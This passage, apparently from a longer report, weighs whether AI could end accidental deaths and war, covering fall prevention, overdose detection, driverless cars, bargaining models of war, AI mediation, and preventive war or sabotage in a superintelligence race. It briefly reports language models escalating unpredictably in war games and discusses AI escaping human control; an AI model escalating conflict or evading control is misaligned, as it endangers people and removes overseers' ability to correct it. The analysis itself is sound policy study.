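Exercise does prevent falls. A Cochrane review by Sherrington and colleagues (2019) found that exercise programmes overall cut the rate of falls among older people living at home by 23%, and that those combining balance and strength training cut it by about 34%. These programmes require instructors and persistence but not AI, though an AI coach might help more people keep going. Doing much better would require robots that can steady a person mid-stumble, or medicine that stops muscle and bone from wasting. The reversal of ageing that Bostrom describes would probably prevent more deaths from falls than any sensor.

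### Drowning, poisoning and fire

Lifeguards often miss drowning swimmers. In 2001, the safety consultants Jeff Ellis and Associates put dummies in more than 500 guarded pools and timed how long guards took to notice them. The average was 1 minute 14 seconds. Camera systems can watch for motionless swimmers, and their makers report rescues, but these reports can't show how many of those swimmers a guard would have reached in time anyway.

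But few of the 300,000 deaths happen in guarded pools. Many victims are small children in poor rural areas who wander into a pond while their parents work. In Bangladesh, Rahman and colleagues (2012) studied village crèches where a local woman was paid to look after children in a single room during those hours. The children who attended were more than 80% less likely to drown. No drowning detector has been shown to have as large an effect.

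Poisoning kills more people than WHO's figure of 84,000, because WHO counts most drug overdoses separately, under drug use. It estimates that opioid overdoses alone killed about 125,000 people in 2019. These deaths are unusually preventable because an opioid overdose slows the victim's breathing, and naloxone, a cheap drug, can restore it if someone gives it within minutes. Nandakumar, Gollakota and Sunshine (2019) turned a smartphone into a sonar that tracks the movement of a person's chest. At a supervised injection site in Vancouver, it detected post-injection pauses in breathing with 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

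That is an impressive result for detection, but the people at greatest risk use drugs alone, and the app could help them only if they ran it and lived near someone with naloxone. Better information hasn't reliably saved lives on its own. The HEALing Communities Study (2024), a randomised trial in 67 American communities, gave local coalitions data and money to spread proven treatments. Deaths from opioid overdose were 47.2 per 100,000 adults in the communities that started early and 51.7 in those that waited, a difference that could be due to chance. US overdose deaths then fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. Researchers still disagree about why, but possible causes include wider use of naloxone and changes in the drug supply.

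Cheap, accurate smoke alarms have existed for half a century. DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002) gave out 20,050 free alarms in deprived parts of inner London and compared these areas with similar ones that got none. Fire injuries did not fall (rate ratio 1.3, interval 0.9 to 1.9), mostly because few households had installed the alarms and kept them working. A smarter alarm would have the same problem unless it came already installed. Most of the world's burn deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many families cook over open flames or with paraffin. Electric cookers and safer wiring would prevent more of these deaths than AI would.

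### Accidents at work

The International Labour Organization estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year, some of whom also appear in the road and fall figures. Robots can take over dangerous jobs, such as clearing a blocked grinder or inspecting a mine roof. A camera system can stop a forklift when someone steps behind it. Such systems exist, but much of the evidence that they work comes from the companies that sell them.

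There is better evidence for using AI to decide which workplaces to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a US programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They then used machine learning to identify the workplaces where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and estimated that inspecting those instead would have prevented more than twice as many. Choosing the sites with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The gain comes from sending inspectors the government already employs to different sites, and the figures are for injuries, not deaths.

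### Could accidents reach zero?

Some people choose to do dangerous things. Per mile, American motorcyclists die at about 28 times the rate of people in cars, according to the US road safety agency, and most riders know that motorcycling is dangerous. Climbers and free divers accept even greater risks. AI could give them better forecasts and faster rescue, but eliminating the danger entirely would mean ending the activity, which raises the question of people's right to take risks.

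Some people take more risks because they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more aggressively, and that the extra deaths, many of them among pedestrians, cancelled out the lives saved. Later research mostly found a much smaller effect. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. The effect seems stronger when the equipment changes how the car handles. In a Munich trial, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

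Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving faster. Passengers in a driverless car can't do that, but pedestrians may take more risks. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to argue that people will step into traffic more freely once they know the cars will always stop. The cars usually would, but they still need more distance to stop on wet roads. Partial automation is worse because it encourages drivers to stop watching the road while still relying on them in an emergency.

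Natural disasters aren't caused by human error, but cheap warnings can prevent many of the deaths when the hazard moves slowly. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Earthquake warnings give people seconds at best. Collapsing buildings cause most earthquake deaths, and greater intelligence alone doesn't strengthen existing buildings.

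The Turkish earthquakes of February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people. Google's warning system for Android phones, which uses the phones to detect shaking, badly underestimated the first shock and sent its most urgent warning to only 469 people. Google's researchers later reran the event with improved software and found that it would have sent that warning to about 10 million. The original error affected almost every phone at once, which is a weakness of software compared with human lookouts, whose mistakes each affect one village.

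Driverless cars have the same weakness. Suppose, as a toy model, that they cover all of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, or about 8.8 billion a day. A faulty update that causes one extra death per million miles would kill about 8,800 people on the first day. About 110 people now die on American roads each day. If the company sends the update to 1% of the fleet first, it would kill about 88 people that day. Gradual release works less well when the fault stays hidden until something rare triggers it everywhere, such as a loss of satellite positioning or an attack by hackers.

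But a central operator can also withdraw all its cars at once when some of them drive badly, which nobody can do with human drivers. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of trouble around construction sites. *Data* reports that the federal records showed no Waymo incidents at such sites on Phoenix freeways.

AI will also cause new accidents. A Cruise self-driving car dragged a pedestrian it had hit because its software began pulling over after the impact. A robot strong enough to lift an old person out of bed could also crush them. Such accidents may be far fewer than the ones AI prevents, but ending accidental death would mean preventing nearly all of them too.

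### The example of the airlines

The strongest reply to the claim that fatal accidents are inevitable is that people once thought the same of plane crashes. Airlines cut the risk to passengers by a factor of about 39 in half a century, without superintelligence. Investigators use flight recorders to study every crash and many near misses, and regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of that type. Pilots can report their own errors with some protection from punishment. Over the years, these practices have removed most of the simple causes of crashes.

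The Boeing 737 MAX shows that learning from crashes can fix a whole fleet, but sometimes only after a second crash. Its flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and every plane of that model had the same flaw. Two of them crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, regulators grounded the fleet worldwide until Boeing had changed the design.

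Driverless fleets are well placed to copy this, perhaps better placed than the airlines were, because the cars record their own crashes and a correction can reach all of them overnight. But the public records are incomplete. Teoh and colleagues found duplicate entries and redacted accounts in the federal crash reports, and no national requirement to publish mileage. They concluded that reading every account by hand, as they had done, couldn't keep up as the fleets grow.

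The aviation argument is weaker where the operators aren't professionals. Hundreds of Americans still die each year in small private planes, whose pilots have less training and follow less strict rules than airline pilots. Most accidental deaths resemble these more than airline crashes. When an old man falls in his bathroom, there is no recording for investigators to study, and no regulator will order changes to every bathroom of that design.

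### What would need a superintelligence?

Existing methods could prevent many accidental deaths. Matching Sweden's road death rate everywhere would save about a million lives a year, nearly a third of all accidental deaths. Sweden achieved that rate with barriers, speed limits, safer cars and strict drink-driving laws. Crèches, naloxone and safer stoves are also established ideas that need funding. AI roughly like today's could reduce road deaths further if the results from a few sunny cities hold elsewhere.

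A superintelligence would matter most where preventing deaths requires a new invention. It might design cheap robots that can rebuild unsafe housing, or find addiction treatments that work much better than current ones. Someone would still have to pay for these inventions and deploy them.

Falls are the hardest obstacle to even a 90% cut in accidental deaths. They account for 684,000 deaths, more than a fifth of the total, so even if every other kind of accident ended, deaths from falls would have to drop by about 54% to reach 90%. Exercise programmes reduce falls by about a quarter among the people who join them, so most of the rest of that drop would have to come from medicine that keeps old people strong.

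## Could AI remove the causes of war?

Unlike nearly all car crashes and falls, a war starts because somebody decides to start it. AI could end war only by changing what governments and rebels have reason to choose, and political scientists have a simple model of that choice.

### Why both sides usually gain from a deal

Even the winners of a war lose lives and money. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops governments from reaching such agreements.

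Suppose that states A and B want the same territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both as shares of what the territory is worth. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. The fight is worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

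The width of the bargaining range doesn't depend on *p*, so two unevenly matched states save as much by settling as two equal ones, though the weaker state gets worse terms.

In the model, there is a true probability of victory, leaders don't enjoy gambling with everything they have, and the two sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Each state is also a single person who bears all of its losses from the war. Real wars happen because some of these assumptions are false, or because the two sides can't find a deal in the range or can't trust each other to keep it.

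### When both sides are too confident

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70%, B puts A's chance at 40%, and war would cost each side 10% of the stake. A then demands at least 60% of the stake and B offers at most 50%, so they can't reach a deal, although both would like to avoid the cost of fighting. In general, overconfidence rules out a deal when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs. Here the gap is 30 points and the costs total 20. If both sides accepted a single estimate of, say, 55%, any share for A between 45% and 65% would suit them both.

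AI could help with some of these disagreements. Modern war is complicated, so two general staffs with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Fearon treats this as a limit of human reasoning, since perfectly rational analysts with identical information should agree. National pride can also distort their estimates. A forecasting system with a long record of accuracy might correct both errors, if leaders believed its forecasts of their own defeat.

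Secrets are a harder problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proving them could have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

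Governments also bluff. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg and discounted the warning, because Russia would have said the same thing if it intended to back down. Fearon shows that this is why, in his model, announcements do not change the risk of war when governments lose nothing by making them. Mobilising an army is more convincing, partly because it makes war more likely.

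A superintelligence advising Germany might have judged Russian resolve better, using intercepted messages and train movements. But Russia could have used one to bluff better. Military strength may also become harder to judge as more of it depends on software, which, unlike battleships, doesn't show up in satellite photographs.

Even when both sides agree about strength, uncertainty about resolve can lead a rational government to risk war. Suppose countries A and B are equally likely to win a war, and A's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the stake. A thinks B's losses are equally likely to be 10% or 40%. B would concede up to 60% of the stake in the first case and up to 90% in the second. If A demands 60%, B will certainly accept. If A demands 90%, there is a 50% chance that B accepts and a 50% chance of war, which is worth 40% to A, so the demand is worth 65% on average. A therefore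 does better by demanding 90% and risking war.

A trusted mediator can reduce this risk. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a mediator who hears each side's secrets in confidence and then recommends a settlement. It proves that, in its model, such a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions, because the recommendations need not reveal to a strong side that its opponent is weak. Some risk of war can remain even then, because if the mediator always rewarded claims of strength, both sides would claim to be strong.

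AI might be good at mediating between governments. A human mediator may favor their own country and will remember what each side reveals. Two governments could in principle inspect an AI program, run it on a sealed machine and erase everything but its recommendation. They would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the program or the machine, and each would be tempted to lie to it.

### How well can anyone forecast a war?

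Statistical models already forecast conflict well. In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013), Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues fitted a model to data up to 2000 and tested it on 2007–2009. It flagged 79% of the cases of internal armed conflict and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful ones.

Much of this success comes from how long conflicts last, so a country that was at war a few years ago is likely to be at war now. New wars are much rarer. Suppose wars break out in 4 of the world's roughly 195 countries in a year, and a model achieves the same rates for new wars. It would flag about 3 of the 4, along with 16 countries that stayed at peace. Governments could send diplomats to all 19, but they couldn't send peacekeepers to all of them.

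The same model predicted that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. So far conflict has increased instead, with a record number of conflicts in 2025. A model can rank countries by risk very well and still be wrong about the worldwide trend.

Newspaper coverage gives some indication of when a war will start. Chadefaux, in *Early Warning Signals for War in the News* (2014), built a weekly index of tension from a century of articles and found that it could predict a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence.

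Håvard Hegre now leads VIEWS, a forecasting system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. For 2026, PRIO (2025) predicted fewer deaths in Ukraine than the 59,600 recorded so far in 2025. Uppsala's full-year figures imply roughly 95,000 deaths in that war, so the earlier count had probably missed many of them. For Sudan, the predicted toll for 2026 had more than doubled in a month. PRIO presented this as a warning, but the increase also suggests that the model was partly responding to violence that had already occurred.

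Forecasters have become more open about such errors. In 2023, PRIO started a contest in which entrants assign probabilities to a range of possible death tolls instead of predicting a single number. This suits a heavy-tailed risk like war, where the most likely toll can be low even though a catastrophe is possible. ACLED, a group that monitors political violence, describes its forecasting system in *CAST methodology*. The system predicts the number of violent events in every country for the next six four-week periods, and ACLED publishes its past accuracy alongside each week's predictions.

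Even unlimited data may not fully explain why some crises lead to war and others don't. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if both governments can see a danger, they can adjust their demands to allow for it. The wars that still happen then come from what they couldn't see, so explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This argument applies to causes that the governments can observe and bargain over. An outsider who knew both sides' secrets could predict war better than chance.

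A correct forecast may not prevent a war either. American officials warned for months that Russia was about to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in February 2022 it did. The warnings gave Ukraine and its allies time to prepare, but they didn't lead to terms that Russia and Ukraine would both accept.

### AI as a mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiments on AI mediation, in which Google DeepMind tested a language model called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. The model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the most promising. The members criticise the winning draft and the model revises it.

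In trials with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. The mediators were members of the public, not trained diplomats, and earned a bonus for statements the group liked. Tessler and colleagues also found that people's views moved about eight percentage points closer together on average, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

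This is good evidence that AI can help people write a statement they agree on. But the participants had no military power, and endorsing a statement committed them to nothing. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, says that despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such tools work. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation, not replace them. This is a serious objection for peace talks, because negotiators who have spent months together may trust each other enough to take a risk that no document could justify.

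In a field trial described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used similar methods with more than 138 people from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The participants agreed on a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84% of participants on each side supported each statement. This agreement is remarkable in wartime, but the participants were already working for peace and did not include the people who would have to stop the fighting.

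Negotiators have begun to try AI too. The UN's Innovation Cell helped mediators in Yemen and Libya hold online dialogues in which software sorted the answers of hundreds of people. A Belfer Center project called MOVE 37 is studying how AI could help negotiators handle large volumes of paperwork. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) gives the example of a UNESCO agreement on AI ethics, which required officials to work through 55,000 public comments and track the positions of 193 countries.

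The most ambitious tool for a current war is Strategic Headwinds, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's position, then used it to look for possible agreement between Russia and Ukraine. White House officials advised on the project during the Biden administration, according to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*. The tool was meant to help Western diplomats, so only the Western side took part in developing it.

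Myshlovska's *Intense Diplomacy without Breakthrough* (2026) describes a year of plans and counter-proposals that had not ended the war in Ukraine by late January 2026. One American-backed draft would have had Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held. Both governments understood the proposal well, so poor drafting was not what held back the talks.

Tools like these can also do harm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) warns that the assumptions built into them may lead them to repeat past mistakes, which is a danger for a model trained on old treaties, many of which failed. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* reports that in testing, some AI systems were more inclined to escalate than others. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries in war games, and all five escalated in ways that were hard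 to predict. Today's models are much more capable, but being better at negotiating doesn't guarantee that they would escalate less.

### Promises that nobody can trust

Two sides can agree on their odds of winning and find a fair division, yet still fight because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking the deal. This is called the commitment problem. To settle a civil war, the rebels usually have to give up their weapons, and the government can then arrest them. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. She argued that the danger of disarming made civil wars harder to settle, and that successful settlement depended on outside guarantees.

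Territory can create the same problem when it affects who would win the next war. If Ukraine gave up the fortified towns it held in Donetsk, Russia would find a new attack easier, so its promise to stop there would be less credible after the handover than before. Fearon uses commitment problems to explain both conflicts over strategic territory and wars to stop a rival from growing stronger. A race to build superintelligence might provoke the second kind.

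AI could make treaty violations easier to catch. It can compare satellite images of every barracks each day and detect when tanks have moved. This would help with treaties that fail because each side fears secret violations, but many violations aren't secret. In 2017 alone, international monitors with cameras and drones recorded about 400,000 ceasefire breaches in eastern Ukraine. The fighting went on because nobody punished either side enough to deter the breaches.

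CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* concludes, partly from its own AI analysis, that lasting agreements need outside mediation, security guarantees and enforcement. Software could handle some of the enforcement. For example, two governments could put money into an account that pays out automatically if inspectors find a violation. But losing money is a weak deterrent when a government thinks its survival is at stake, and an automatic military response would be dangerous if the sensors were wrong. A single AI strong enough to punish any violator would solve this problem, but it is unclear who could stop that AI.

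### Goods that two sides will not share

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as who should be king or who should control a holy site. Fearon doubts that many things are truly indivisible. Governments can pay for territory, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also trade a concession in one dispute for a concession in another, and they could even draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts and avoid a war.

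Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery gives each side a fair chance at the whole prize without fighting, but the loser can refuse to hand the prize over and fight anyway. If both sides could trust each other to accept the result, the prize would not need to be divisible.

AI could search for trades that people have missed. A superintelligent negotiator might look through millions of packages of territory, money, water rights and security arrangements, and find one that each side prefers to war. This would help most in disputes over many issues that the sides prioritize differently, and least when voters or fellow officers would remove any leader who signed.

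Moral and religious commitments can make the offer of a trade offensive. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about possible compromises over issues such as land and the right of return. Participants who held the issue sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence when money or other material benefits were added to the compromise. Their opposition softened when the other side instead made a symbolic sacrifice, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own. An AI mediator could learn to suggest apologies as well as payments, but an apology has to come from the people who did the harm, or from their leaders.

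### Leaders who gain from war

Ordinary people bear most of the costs of a war, and the leader who starts it may bear almost none. Fearon thinks this is very important in practice, although he leaves it out of his model. We can add it by changing *a*. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 55% and war would cost B 10% of the stake, so B will concede up to 65%. A's leader bears none of the costs and expects the war to keep him in power, which he values at 15% of the stake, so he will accept no less than 70%. The leaders therefore can't agree on a deal, even though some deals would be better than war for both countries.

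More accurate information won't stop such a leader, because he isn't making a mistake. AI might help his citizens see through his reasons for war or organise against him, but AI could also free him from depending on them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would need fewer people. Robots would also cut deaths among its own soldiers, and in the bargaining model anything that reduces the losses from war narrows the bargaining range.

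### Would abundance end war?

Some people hope that AI will make everyone so rich that nobody has anything to fight over. Research on civil wars gives this idea some support. Fearon and Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They found that a country with $1,000 less income per person had about 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They thought poverty mattered mainly because it goes with weak police and armies and makes it easier to recruit rebels. If so, AI-driven growth would help most where it also built a functioning state.

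The effect of new wealth on violence depends on who receives it. Dube and Vargas, in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), compared violence across districts of Colombia as world prices changed. When the price of coffee fell, violence rose in the coffee districts, because farm workers lost income and joining an armed group became more attractive. When the price of oil rose, violence rose in the oil districts, because there was more to steal. Income from AI could resemble income from oil more than income from coffee if it comes from a few data centres that employ hardly anyone.

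Abundance could make wars between states either less or more likely. Rich countries have more to lose from a war, which widens the bargaining range. If people could make food and energy cheaply anywhere, a province with good soil or a gas field would also be less worth fighting for. But in the model, the bargaining range depends on how large the losses from war are relative to the stake, and control of the institutions that produce the abundance could be the largest stake in history.

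People also fight over things that an economy can't produce. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow classified the motives behind 94 wars since 1648. Standing, meaning a state's rank and honour in the eyes of others, accounted for 58% of the motives, security for 18%, revenge for 10% and material interest for 7%. Other historians would classify many of these wars differently, since leaders who want territory often talk about honour. Even if the true share for standing were half as large, growth would leave a major cause of war in place, because only one country can be the most powerful, however rich they all become.

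Europe before 1914 was richer and more closely connected by trade than it had ever been. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, even for the victor. The First World War was consistent with his argument, since it impoverished most of the countries that fought it, but it also showed that governments may fight a war that makes them poorer.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

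Amodei is much less optimistic about peace than about health. His essay on how AI could go well, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), assumes systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Even so, he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace" (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Human conflict is adversarial, and AI can help both sides. He expects AI to reduce disease and poverty much more directly than it promotes peace.

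He therefore proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same deal. Corr, a political scientist who supports the plan, wants the G7 and NATO to start it within months.

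The bargaining model suggests why this might work. Overwhelming superiority leaves less room for two sides to disagree about who would win, and sharing the benefits of AI gives a rival something to lose by fighting. In the earlier example, A demanded 60% and B offered 50%. If fighting would also cost B access to AI medicine and technology worth another 20% of the stake, B would offer up to 70%, so a deal becomes possible even though neither side has changed its view of how a war would go.

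The drawback is that B gives up more to whoever controls the technology than it would have before. B also has to believe that the coalition will keep its side of the bargain once B can no longer compete, which is another commitment problem. Amodei himself notes that American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, which didn't happen.

The plan also depends on the idea that more democracies would mean fewer wars. Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, but *Democratization and the Danger of War* (Mansfield and Snyder, 1995) found that states becoming democratic were more likely to fight than states whose regimes weren't changing. Later researchers have disputed how widely this finding applies.

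In his 2026 essays, Amodei still supports a coalition of democracies but is more pessimistic about peace. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he worries that autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice from AI (a "virtual Bismarck") tend to favour autocracies. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also fears that democratic governments, or AI companies such as his own, could misuse the technology, and he wants firm limits on both, but he still thinks democracies have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his policy essay of June 2026 again calls for a democratic coalition and tighter chip controls. It compares a country with AI facing one without it to Marines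 fighting medieval swordsmen.

His critics object most to the contest itself. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy would damage American security, regardless of its ethics, because the race would probably produce a machine that neither side could control. Current Affairs calls his division of the world into democracies and autocracies childlike, and says it makes an arms race seem necessary. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about export controls, but says in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that describing the situation so adversarially makes a good outcome less likely.

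The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace research at the University of Notre Dame, recommends diplomacy while there is still time to agree on safeguards. Limits on AI would be hard to verify, though, because a government can copy a program in minutes and hide it on an ordinary-looking server. A rival that suspected cheating would also need some way to respond. The diplomats would face a commitment problem at least as hard as the one in Amodei's plan.

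## Could the race to build superintelligence start a war?

If a coalition tried to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, as Amodei proposed, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it succeeded. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

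The article that introduced Fearon's bargaining model also covers shifts in power over time. Suppose state A is about to build superintelligence and state B isn't. They share something that produces benefits every year, and the winner of a war would own it permanently. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ today and *p*₂ next year. Fighting would reduce B's benefits by an amount *b*, and both sides value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's.

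The most A can offer B for keeping the peace is everything the stake produces this year. A can also promise to be generous next year, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. Fearon shows that B attacks now if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)².

Suppose the stake produces 1 unit a year and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10 units. A has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but superintelligence would raise that to 90% next year. B loses 1 unit in any war, whoever wins. The left side of the condition is then 0.31 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. If B fights now, it expects half of the 10 units, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, it gets at most 1 unit this year and nothing afterwards, because a war next year would be worth a tenth of the 10 units, minus 1, which is zero. B fights even though neither side has misjudged anything and both would be better off with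 a deal that A could be trusted to keep.

Powell's 2006 article states the condition more generally. Bargaining fails when the rising state's strength grows so fast that the increase exceeds what the two sides would save by not fighting. If A's chance of winning rose from 50% to 90% over ten years, at four points a year, A could compensate B each year and there would be no war. But B would tolerate a rise of only about seven points in a single year, so an intelligence explosion is much more dangerous in this model than slow progress towards the same result.

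B also has to believe that superintelligence is coming. If A's project either works next year or never works, B attacks only if it thinks the project has more than about a 17% chance of working. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as there is no concrete evidence of it. They worry that this leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI, but think it also makes preventive war less likely. Convincing governments that superintelligence is close could therefore make an attack more tempting.

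Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. In the example, B no longer wants to attack once war would do it more than 4 units of damage, or 40% of the stake, and a nuclear war would surely do more than that. History fits this fairly well. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

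Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They find this easier to imagine if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The risk of war also depends heavily on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Amodei fears it might. Fearon has argued more recently that countermeasures would defeat attempts to do this. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

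Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such a crisis. A blockade of the island could set back an American AI project without an attack on American soil, though it would hurt Chinese companies too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

B could use sabotage instead of war to stop the shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe how this might work. A state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence could start with spying, go on to cyberattacks that ruin the rival's training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. If every state expects this response, none gains by making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),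 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists, because large data centres are fragile and hard to hide.

The main objection is that the comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't hold. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run would set off an intelligence explosion, and a company could make the decisive advance in software without building anything a satellite can see. In their 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against relying on sabotage. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If each year's attacks have a 70% chance of stopping the project for that year, it still has about a 66% chance of succeeding within three years.

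*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of this by advising governments on how to make the threat more stable. They should say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, if possible with inspections. The threat of sabotage can also deter without being certain to succeed, since a government may hold back from a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars if it thinks a rival will probably wreck it.

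That seems right but incomplete, and MAIM has the advantage of requiring very little trust. But both countries would be attacking each other's most valuable infrastructure, or preparing to, for as long as superintelligence remained possible. An ordinary data centre failure could look like an attack. A government that thought its own project was about to succeed would also have a reason to finish it quickly and in secret.

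### Agreeing not to build it

Like Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, expects the race to produce a machine that nobody could control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that whichever country built it first would lose power to it along with everyone else. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, mainly by limiting computing power. He also wants them to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of those three traits.

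Critics object that this gives up the greatest benefits of AI, perhaps including the friendly superintelligence that is supposed to end war. Aguirre answers that tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical research, and that each country has a selfish reason to stop even if its rivals don't. Only governments that accept his view of control would find the second argument convincing. A government that thinks it has an even chance of staying in control might still take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

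In Aguirre's argument, the belief that A's machine will escape control should persuade A to stop. But the same belief gives B a stronger reason to attack if A carries on, because B then expects to lose everything even if A has no hostile plans.

The most detailed proposal for a halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains the draft text of a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty bases its limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system.

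| Scale of training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

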